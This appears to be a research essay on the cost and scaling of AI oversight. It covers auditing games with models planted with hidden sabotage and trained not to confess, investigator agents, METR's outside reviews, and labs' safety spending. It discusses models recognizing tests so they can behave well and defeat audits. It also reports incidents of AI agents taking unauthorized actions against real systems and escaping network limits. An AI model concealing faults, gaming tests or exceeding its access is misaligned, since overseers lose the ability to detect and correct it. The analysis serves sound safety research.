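The researcher classified all five models correctly, and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each control. The audit took 0.4 person-hours per model, which costs about $40 at a salary of $200,000 a year. By comparison, one satisfying explanation from circuit tracing took roughly 12 hours. The $40 excludes the work of building Petri and writing its instructions, most of which Anthropic can reuse. It also comes from a single game, and flipping a coin for each model would give five correct answers one time in 32.

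Two hours was enough only because Petri had ranked the transcripts. Reading all 2,100 at five minutes each would take 175 hours, so the researcher could have read only about 1% of them in two hours.

But on their own, Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but averaging the scores hid it. For example, if 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is still below 2.04. The saboteurs also stood out less because the controls misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, in scattered ways. If the controls had behaved as well as the released models, the scores alone would have identified all three saboteurs.

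The amount of human labor in this audit depended on how erratic the models were, which may have little to do with their size. Much of the labor also made up for a weakness in Petri, which summarized its results by their average. A summary based on the worst transcripts might have removed some of the work.

### AI agents looking for planted faults

Anthropic had also tried leaving the whole search to AI. In 2025 its researchers gave the model from the Marks experiment to an investigator agent that could chat with it, analyze its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If the attempts were independent, four would be enough for a 43% chance of at least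 one success. With more than four agents, either the agents must have made some of the same mistakes or correct findings must have sometimes been lost when the results were combined. The researchers had also used this exercise to develop the agent, so its success rate may be too high.

A second agent, built to try many situations quickly, found 7 of 10 faults planted in other models, but a person had to review its many transcripts. A third wrote tests for a behavior a researcher had already named. Its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it in 88% of runs.

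*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviors in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. The behaviors include flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behavior from sample conversations, and half from 40,000 fictional documents describing it. The researchers also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stronger method explicitly penalized confessions. These combinations give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

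The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

| Tools, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
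| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The last three tools work only with text and are meant to reveal what the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. None of these worked better than ordinary chat until the researchers added a helper model that wrote many varied prompts. The agent, which chose its own tools, did not try text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

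Tools that read or change activations helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five tools of this kind raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The agent sometimes followed false leads, particularly with honesty steering, which often made the model confess to faults it did not have.

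Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped find one fault, a bias against AI regulation. In one version of the model, the chat-only agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, which revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government, the agent found it in 8. It found the bias in 15 runs with text completion, and also in 15 with prefilling with a helper model.

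Interpretability has helped more in other tests. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to the agents' successes on the Marks model. Anthropic's later tool for describing activations in words also made an automated auditor several times as likely to succeed. One likely reason for the difference is that this auditor found almost nothing without the tool, so any extra evidence helped, whereas in *AuditBench* chatting with the model already revealed a third of the faults. A laboratory deciding what to buy should therefore compare an interpretability tool with the best cheap alternative, which may be a helper model that writes better prompts.

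These runs are cheap. At Haiku 4.5's launch price of $5 per million output tokens, writing 25,000 tokens costs 12.5 cents. Testing all 13 tool configurations took 11,648 runs, or about $1,500 of output. The total cost was higher because this figure excludes the text the agent read and the compute for the models under study and the helper models.

Checking the ten guesses could cost much more than the run that produced them. In *AuditBench*, a program checks them against the known answer, but an auditor of a real model would have to investigate each one. If a person spent half an hour on each guess, the checking would cost $500 per run, about 4,000 times as much as the agent's output.

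*AuditBench* also shows how hard it would be to measure a scaling exponent for audits. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, so finding a fault took an average of about two runs on the easiest type and four and a half on the hardest. All these models have the same number of parameters and the same 14 behaviors, and differ only in how the researchers trained them. Someone comparing large and small models could easily mistake a difference in training for an effect of size. Sheshadri and colleagues also released 14-billion-parameter models with the same behaviors, but two sizes from different model families cannot establish a trend.

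### What planted faults leave out

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted fault, and the agent has to name a fault. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The benchmark includes no harmless models, so it can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a dangerous hidden fault, and that an auditor catches 58% of these, the best rate in *AuditBench*, but wrongly flags 20% of harmless models. Then only about 3% of flagged models are dangerous, so most of the follow-up work goes to false alarms. A clean result is much less reassuring than it sounds, because it only lowers the chance of a fault from 1% to about 0.5%.

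Treutlein and colleagues included harmless models, and their auditor never rated one as more likely than not to be a saboteur. But the auditor still saw red flags that would have required follow-up in a real audit. The two hours do not include the time this follow-up would have taken.

Planted faults are also narrow. *AuditBench* made small adjustments to a finished model to give it one specific behavior. Earlier research suggests that such training changes a small and readable part of the model, so faults that develop gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find. The saboteur models were even easier to find in one respect, because the researchers hadn't trained them to conceal their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues list subtler sabotage, concealment and the ability to recognize a test as harder cases that remain to be tried. A model that can recognize a test could defeat the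 method entirely by behaving well in all 2,100 transcripts.

Planted faults can also be unrealistically hard to find. A natural fault might show up in ordinary conversation, while *AuditBench* models were specially trained not to admit theirs. On balance, though, the success rates above probably overstate how often auditors would find the faults that worry people most, which nobody has listed in advance and a capable model might try to hide.

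### What outside audits take

Audits of real frontier models take weeks, and the people doing them spend much of that time on the company's documents and procedures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, piloted an assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a four-week assessment window for all four companies.

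Access has increased since then. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If all six had worked on it full-time for those three weeks, the assessment would have taken 720 person-hours and cost $72,000 at $200,000 a year each. That is less than a thousandth of a $100 million training run. The estimate leaves out preparation, compute and the time of Anthropic's staff, but even if it is ten times too low, the price of outside auditors does not limit this kind of check.

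Evaluators have published few full accounts of what it costs to test AI agents. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that assessing a whole agent remains expensive. The software around a model, called a harness, can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator may have to test several combinations of model and harness. Paying people to attempt the same tasks for comparison is also expensive. METR points out that current agents can complete tasks that would take people weeks on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. One three-week attempt by a programmer would cost $12,000, so one attempt at each of 50 such tasks would cost $600,000.

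A test can also take much longer to interpret than to run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 in 43 runs with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of them the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI reported this on August 4, and Anthropic published its own analysis of the nine transcripts 80 days later. Someone had to work out what the model had understood and intended, which a score couldn't show, though nobody worked on the transcripts for the full 80 days.

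Forty-three runs were plenty to find a fault that appeared in a fifth of them. If the fault had appeared in only one run in a thousand, AISI would have had a 4% chance of seeing it in 43 runs and would have needed about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. The number of runs needed therefore depends on how rare a fault the auditor has to rule out. If larger models are used more widely or can do more harm, the tolerable fault rate falls, and the number of runs rises in inverse proportion to it.

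### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review from October 2026 shows how much an outside check can do without running any tests. Anthropic had argued, in nearly 60 pages of its *Risk Report* (2026), not counting the appendix, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. One step in the argument is that severe, pervasive misalignment would probably have come to light, partly because of the company's own alignment assessment.

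Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it was published without redactions.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that appeared only in the internal version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

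Three people could find the evidence inadequate by reading a document, but producing adequate evidence would take far more work, and nobody has shown how to do it. The reason they gave for agreeing with Anthropic, that its models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, will not last. As models become more capable, a company will increasingly have to show that they would not try to cause one. Audits would then have to answer a harder question for each new generation, which would raise the scaling exponent even if testing itself took no more work.

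METR's reviews of another part of Anthropic's reports, on the risks of automating research, suggest that deeper access helps reviewers reach more specific conclusions. In May, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. For the August report, METR had extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These were different reports about different models, so access may not explain the whole change, but a reviewer with only the company's written argument would have found it hard to reach such a specific conclusion.

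The public learns less from this access than METR does. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping other developers, removing most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto the findings, but it decides which details fall into the categories it may redact. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and another evaluator could check it only by getting the same access and repeating much of the work.

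Audits of this kind also lack anything like a chip team's tape-out conditions to show when they are finished. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that an outsider could verify, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on alignment tests. Until that changes, the cost of an audit mostly reflects how much time and access the auditor was given.

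### Whether AI auditors remove the labor limit

AI already reads transcripts on a scale that people could not manage. In July 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts and a later one of about 481 million. The later scan began by searching for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. One person working full time, spending five minutes on each flagged transcript, would have needed about 380 years.

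Reading the transcripts probably took little compute. If the average transcript had 10,000 tokens, Claude read 92 billion tokens. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a reader model of the same size would use about 0.3% as much compute as the training run. This share will rise if companies run more agents for each model they train, because there will be more transcripts to read.

But the first scan had missed a fourth break-in, because the AI agent it relied on to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while people were assembling transcripts to share with METR. The larger scan found nothing else as serious. Preparing for the outside audit exposed a gap in the company's own search, a benefit that counting the auditor's hours would miss.

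The remaining work is mostly judgment, such as deciding where to look, which leads to follow and when the evidence is good enough. The AI agents in these games were weaker at this. Treutlein and colleagues found that Petri's overall report left out clear sabotage recorded in its own notes. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as chat-only agents. Half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which was not among the planted faults.

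Each of these habits would hurt an audit, although Epoch AI was not testing auditors. Relying on a first attempt resembles how the 2025 investigator agent fixated on early ideas. *AuditBench* found a similar problem when one autoencoder feature almost directly revealed that a model cheats on programming tests, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Better models will probably reduce these problems, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Sheshadri and colleagues used it.

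An AI auditor can also miss faults in a model closely related to it. Two models trained on similar data may treat the same answers as normal, so the auditor may overlook a faulty answer, or have the same fault itself. Treutlein and colleagues made their saboteurs from a version of Sonnet 4.5 and used that same version to judge how often the saboteurs misbehaved. This was reasonable because they had added the sabotage themselves and had a harmless original to use. A company auditing a new model has no such original. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors in the argument but is weak evidence about faults that Claude models share.

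Shared errors also limit how much a company gains by running more auditors. In *AuditBench*, the chat-only agent's success rate varied widely between faults. It found a bias toward animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, so extra runs were hardly necessary. It found the bias against AI regulation at a rate of only 1 in 16, which would give eight runs a 40% chance of finding it. If every run had the agent's average success rate of 35.5%, eight runs would find 97% of the faults.

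Suppose that a fraction s of faults is invisible to every copy of an auditor, and that each copy independently misses any other fault with probability q. After n runs,

share of faults missed = s + (1 − s) × qⁿ.

Suppose 10% of faults are invisible to an AI agent however many times it runs (s = 10%), and each run has a 50% chance of catching any other fault (q = 50%). One run then misses 55% of faults and five runs miss 13%. Twenty runs cost four times as much as five and still miss 10%. Adding a person, or a model from another developer, that catches half of the invisible faults would reduce the share missed to 5%.

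Researchers could measure s with auditing games, by asking people, and models from several developers, to find the same planted faults and recording which ones each misses. A lab with another $1,000 to spend would then have some basis for choosing between 8,000 more runs of the same agent, at 12.5 cents each, and ten hours of a person's time.

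## What laboratories spend and what rules require

Companies rarely publish what they spend on oversight, and the few percentages they do publish have different denominators. Readers have to convert these percentages before comparing them with each other or with the price of a tool or audit.

### Converting between training runs and research budgets

Denain and Wu's estimates of how much research compute spending goes to final training runs make the conversion possible. If that share is f, then

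oversight cost as a share of research compute = oversight cost as a share of final runs × f.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and 9.6% of that, or about $480 million, went to final training runs. A set of interpretability tools would have cost about $72 million, or 1.4% of research compute spending, if it cost 15% as much as those runs, the proportion reported for the first Gemma Scope.

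Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute during a week in July 2026. The last column of the table reverses the conversion to show what 6% of research compute would be as a share of final runs at each of the other companies.

| Company | Final runs as a share of research compute | 15% of final runs, as a share of research compute | 6% of research compute, as a share of final runs |
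|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 1.4% | 63% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 1.8% | 49% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 3.4% | 27% |

If Anthropic divided its research compute the way OpenAI did in 2024, its safety work used more than half as much compute as its final training runs.

These shares are rough. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu compared disclosed research spending with the estimated cost of training the models released about a quarter later. To convert operations into dollars, they assumed that the main stage of training used 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum speed and that an hour on one chip cost $1.50 to $3.00. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the research spending still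 includes work on Hailuo.

Companies at the frontier may devote a smaller share to final runs than their followers do, because they have to test many ideas that others can later copy. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally. If the pattern is real, a given audit will take up the smallest share of research compute at the companies with the most capable models.

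Research compute is the better denominator for deciding whether a company can afford a check, since the check's compute would come out of that budget. The final training run is better for studying how checking scales with the model, because research compute also includes many projects unrelated to the model under study.

### OpenAI's two figures of 20%

The best-known commitment dates from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. A few days later Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never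 given it the promised amount.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% applied only to compute secured by July 2023. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its compute also tripled each year, starting from 1 unit in the first year of the pledge, it would total 40 units over four years (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). A fifth of the original unit, used for all four years, would be 0.8 units, or 2% of that total. In the fourth year, it would be only 0.7% of that year's compute. A lasting commitment therefore has to include a share of future compute as well.

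OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute a model uses to produce its outputs. This figure has a completely different denominator from the earlier 20%. Small detectors read the model's activations at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and reasoning. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to staff, who should pause the job if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

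We can estimate how much compute monitoring adds to a training run from the operation counts for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes about 10 operations per parameter per token, including 2 to generate the text. If monitoring adds 20% to those 2, it adds 0.4 to the total of 10, or 4%. The share of chip time would be larger because, as Denain and Wu note, generating text uses chips less efficiently than training on it. If generation took half of the chip time, monitoring would add 10% to the total chip time. OpenAI says that the overhead varies substantially between workloads, and the August statement doesn't give the total amount of inference OpenAI monitors, so outsiders cannot convert the 20% into dollars.

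An overhead proportional to inference has a scaling exponent of 1 relative to inference compute. OpenAI's total monitoring cost can still rise faster than its inference, because the company has been monitoring a growing share of that inference. In August it required the new system for training and evaluations that involved tools in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of the stronger Astra model with tools. By November it was monitoring all inference by frontier models in research and internal use, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's new safety document.

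That document, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers a model's path from research to internal use and then public release. Its headings are about containment, testing, monitoring and incidents, but not spending. One case it discusses does give an idea of the human time involved. On September 20, an AI agent in training exploited a flaw in network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has since built a control system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Staff still need time to decide whether to give that order.

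After the incident, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer. Together the pauses lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year. OpenAI lost less than 7% of its annual compute, because the pauses covered only some of its work and the chips may have had other uses. But delaying an important model can be expensive even if every chip stays busy, and a count of compute and labor would not include that expense. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its tighter security but gave no figure for either.

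### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's 6% is the most useful disclosure so far because it has a clear denominator. But it covers only one week, and the company chose what to count as safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would make them more credible. The company also expects its figures to change if AI developers agree to slow down together, so the 6% can't be used to predict what Anthropic would spend under such an agreement.

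Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If research and development took two-thirds, or $5.9 billion, and safety work used 6% of that throughout the six months, safety compute cost about $360 million. The labor for METR's three-week assessment at Anthropic in October cost an estimated $72,000, about a five-thousandth as much.

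The $360 million is an estimate of compute for all safety work, which would include, for example, training models to refuse dangerous requests. There is no public figure for the part that goes to interpretability and audits. The estimate is also out of date. Josh You estimates Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, more than its compute bill for the whole first half.

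Labor costs are even harder to estimate. When Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a staff-based oversight ratio for Anthropic, one of the companies they most want to audit.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty doesn't include a minimum budget. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists ten main takeaways from his close reading of the filing. They include cash, compute commitments and profits, but no figure for safety spending. He thinks the filing greatly plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

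A company selling shares may want to understate its safety spending to reassure investors that it won't reduce profits much, but overstate it to impress regulators. A figure with a stated definition that outsiders can check is more useful than either account.

### Counting publications and people

Because laboratories disclose so little, some people have looked for indirect measures. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers listed by Google DeepMind. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company.

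The share of safety publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from 2023, and that people judging by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

The samples are small for a conclusion like that. Anthropic's 86 posts cover five years, or about 17 a year. If each post had an even chance of being about safety, the yearly share of safety posts would have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. For OpenAI, with about six posts a year, it would be 20 points. Fitting a smooth curve reduces this noise, but Finke acknowledges that the confidence ranges for the companies overlap or nearly do.

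When Finke posted *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* on a forum, a reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work only on a separate alignment site, which the count had missed. Including it could easily change the result. If 40 of the 86 posts were about safety, for instance, adding 30 missing safety posts would raise the share from 47% to 60%. If more of Anthropic's safety posts had moved to that site over time, the move alone could explain the downward trend. Finke agreed that a new version should include the site.

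A more basic objection is that frontier companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models, but are more willing to publish safety research. If a company publishes 9 of its 90 capabilities projects and 8 of its 10 safety projects, safety will make up 47% of its publications but 10% of its projects. Finke had expected companies to publish successful capabilities work after about six months, but the commenter who raised the objection thought they mostly never publish it. At DeepMind, the safety share looks smaller instead, because the company publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to language models.

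Finke describes the count as accurate but doubts that it tracks the thing of interest, which seems right. The count reflects what companies choose to talk about, and even a perfect count would treat a short blog post the same as a project that took a year and millions of dollars of compute.

Headcounts measure labor more directly. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which Olson calls a rough estimate, and compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error. If the plane held 300 people and each cost $1 million a year, the total would be $300 million a year. That is less than 1% of the rate at which Anthropic alone was spending on compute by the third quarter of 2026, which was almost $40 billion a year.

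Headcounts by job title can miss a lot of checking. On chip projects in 2022, only about half of the engineers were verification engineers, but verification took about 74% of the labor because designers did so much of it. A count of safety staff at AI companies would likewise leave out the testing that engineers do on the models they build, as well as the work of the AI agents that now read most of the transcripts. Olson's estimate could therefore be several times too low, but correcting it probably wouldn't bring AI companies anywhere near the one-to-one ratio of chip projects.

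### The proposal to spend a third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research was lagging and cited an estimate that it made up only 1% to 3% of AI publications.

A third of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 was about $1.7 billion, or 3.5 times the cost of its final runs. Anthropic would have to raise its share from 6% to 33%. But the proposal covers much more than oversight as defined here, including making models more robust and studying their effects on society, so a company could meet it while spending little on understanding any particular model.

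The number is a judgment about priorities, not an estimate of what the necessary work would cost. No such estimate existed in 2024. The best argument for a large fixed share is that companies left to themselves will spend too little, because they would not bear all the harm from a faulty model. If every company had to spend the same share, none would be at a disadvantage to a rival that skipped the work.

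More spending doesn't always lead to better understanding. ARC, for example, lacks a satisfactory method even for small trained networks, and five times as much compute would not necessarily produce one. A company that had to spend a third of its budget immediately might spend much of that money on whatever safety work uses the most compute. I expect this would be running more tests, since they are easy to scale up.

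A required share would also give companies a reason to relabel existing work. Suppose a company spends 6% of its research compute on safety work and another 25% on inference that it has to monitor. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for that inference, it takes up 5% of research compute. By counting monitoring as safety work, the company could raise its reported share from 6% to 11% without doing anything new. Monitoring is a legitimate part of oversight, so an inspector might have no reason to object, but the new figure would not be comparable with the old one.

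### Legal requirements

The main law on these resources is the European Union's AI Act. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, and it requires developers to evaluate such models and reduce the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's practices for models that the Act covers, but the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on a legal compute threshold.

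The Act itself doesn't set a budget for evaluation. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more detailed. Under its safety and security chapter, companies should give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and compute. Evaluation teams should have enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs, engineers to help find bugs in the tests, and adequate time. The Code's guide for most risks is at least 20 business days.

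Twenty business days is four weeks, the same as the assessment window in METR's pilot with four AI companies. Ten people working full-time for four weeks would work 1,600 hours, which would cost $160,000 at the $200,000 salary used for earlier estimates. If chips run at a quarter of their maximum speed and cost $2 an hour each, both within Denain and Wu's ranges, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $22 million. The team's labor would be 0.7% of that cost, or 0.07% of the cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations.

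So a company that always did the suggested minimum with the same team would have a scaling exponent of zero. The Code does not automatically allow this, because time, staff and compute must all be adequate for the risk. A regulator could reasonably decide that a more capable model needs a larger team or a longer evaluation. But "adequate" is hard to enforce when nobody knows how much work a given level of assurance takes. A company will also usually know more than the regulator about what its evaluators lacked.

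Since January 2026, California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Act or Code requires them to spend a particular share of their budgets on this work.

Pachocki's proposal for common capability limits would set a standard of understanding instead of a budget. If a better method cut the cost of meeting the standard by nine-tenths, a laboratory could keep the savings, whereas a one-third rule would require it to spend the money on something else. But it is hard to write a standard that an outsider can check. Chip teams have a specification for that purpose, and the measures available for language models, such as reconstruction error and success at finding planted faults, are not yet good enough to replace one.

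## Whether the ratio can hold as models grow

Chip design has the longest record of checking effort. Its labor exponent is about 1, meaning that checking labor has grown roughly in proportion to design labor. If the same held for AI, the oversight ratio would stay level as models grew, but it may not hold because chips differ from language models in several ways.

### How well the comparison with chips holds up

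Chip engineers check a design against a written specification. A developer can publish rules for how a language model should behave, but no document specifies what its billions of weights should do, so the auditor has to decide what counts as a fault as well as look for one. A defender of the comparison between chips and models could reply that chip specifications have gaps and errors too. Engineers forget to list situations, teams make incompatible assumptions, and on one account the error in the Pentium's division table was in the table's definition.

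That reply works for narrow rules. An auditor can test whether a coding model deletes files that the user wanted to keep, much as a chip team tests whether every request gets an answer. But nobody knows how to turn a rule such as "has no plan to deceive its developers" into a list of test cases. Even with a specification, chip projects spend almost three hours on verification for each hour of design. Reaching the same level of assurance for a model would probably take a larger share of the work, if it is possible at all.

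Chips also consist of blocks that engineers can check separately, whereas every layer of a language model reads from and adds to the same running total. But chips may be less separable than they look, since Foster's preferred explanation for the fall in first-silicon success is that correct blocks interact badly. Suppose checking one block takes 1 unit of work and checking one pair of blocks takes a hundredth of a unit. A product with 10 blocks has 45 pairs, so checking it takes 10.45 units. Checking takes 149.5 units for 100 blocks and 5,995 for 1,000. The scaling exponent is about 1.2 over the first tenfold increase and 1.6 over the second. An industry could therefore measure an exponent close to 1 for many years and still see it climb toward 2, so the chip record may be an unreliable guide even to future chips.

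Another difference is that a developer can retrain or withdraw a faulty model, while a chipmaker may have to pay for new masks and wait months. Under the stopping rule that chip teams can use, cheaper corrections justify less checking before release. But at about $22 million per 10²⁵ operations, retraining a model from scratch with 10²⁶ operations costs about $220 million, more than five times as much as a set of masks for a 3-nanometer chip. Developers usually give the model some further training instead, which can leave the fault in place and teach the model to hide it. Withdrawal comes too late if an agent has already broken into someone's computers, and it is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. So developers can reasonably check less for faults such as clumsy answers, but not for faults that could do lasting harm.

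The most serious difference between models and chips is that a model may behave better when someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves well in those. The fault then appears in one test in 10,000, so an auditor needs 30,000 runs instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model recognizes 99% of tests, the auditor needs 300,000 runs, and if it recognizes all of them, no number is enough. More capable models will probably recognize tests more often, so the number of runs needed could rise steeply even if the fault became no more common.

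Auditors can respond by replaying real tasks, or by checking the activations for signs that the model represents the task as probably a test. They can also monitor the model in real use, where there is no test to detect, but the model may do damage before they catch the problem. The chip surveys involve no comparable problem, so the exponent drawn from them does not account for it.

The chip record is therefore a weak guide to what the oversight ratio for AI should be or how it will change, but its lessons about method apply better. Verification's share of labor stayed flat while first-silicon success fell sharply, so a laboratory should record the faults its checks miss as well as what it spends on checking. It should also count the checking done by people outside its safety team, and keep old tests to reuse on new models.

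### Running the formula

If the building cost grows by a factor of g each year, the power law from the beginning gives

ratio after t years = ratio now × g^(t × (b − 1)).

Suppose the ratio starts at 15% of the final training run, as for the first Gemma Scope, and training compute grows fourfold a year. After five years, training compute is 1,024 times as large, and the ratio is 60% if b is 1.2, still 15% if b is 1, and just under 4% if b is 0.8.

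The fourfold figure is slightly out of date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold annual growth for frontier language models, with a 90% range of four to six. At fivefold growth, training compute increases 3,125 times in five years. The ratio then reaches 75% at b = 1.2 and falls to 3% at b = 0.8. Varying the growth rate across that range only moves the 75% figure between 60% and 90%, so the exponent matters much more than the growth rate.

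The evidence so far suggests very different exponents:

| Exponent | Evidence | Ratio after five years, from 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Probes for a fixed list of questions, if parameters and training text grow together | 0.3% |
| 1 | Chip verification labor compared with design labor; ARC's target for explanations | 15% |
| 1.1 | Cross-layer transcoders, at the sizes Ameisen and colleagues chose | 34% |
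| 1.3 | Autoencoders whose dictionaries and training text both grow as fast as the model's parameters | 170% |
| 2 | Proofs about programs such as seL4 | 47,000% |

These rows measure different things, and most of the methods don't start at 15%. A probe starts at about one 24-millionth of training compute. One set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B started at 1.3%. At b = 1.3, the compute for such a set would equal training compute after about nine years, compared with four years from a start of 15%. A method with an exponent above 1 can therefore remain practical for several generations of models if it starts at a small enough fraction of training compute.

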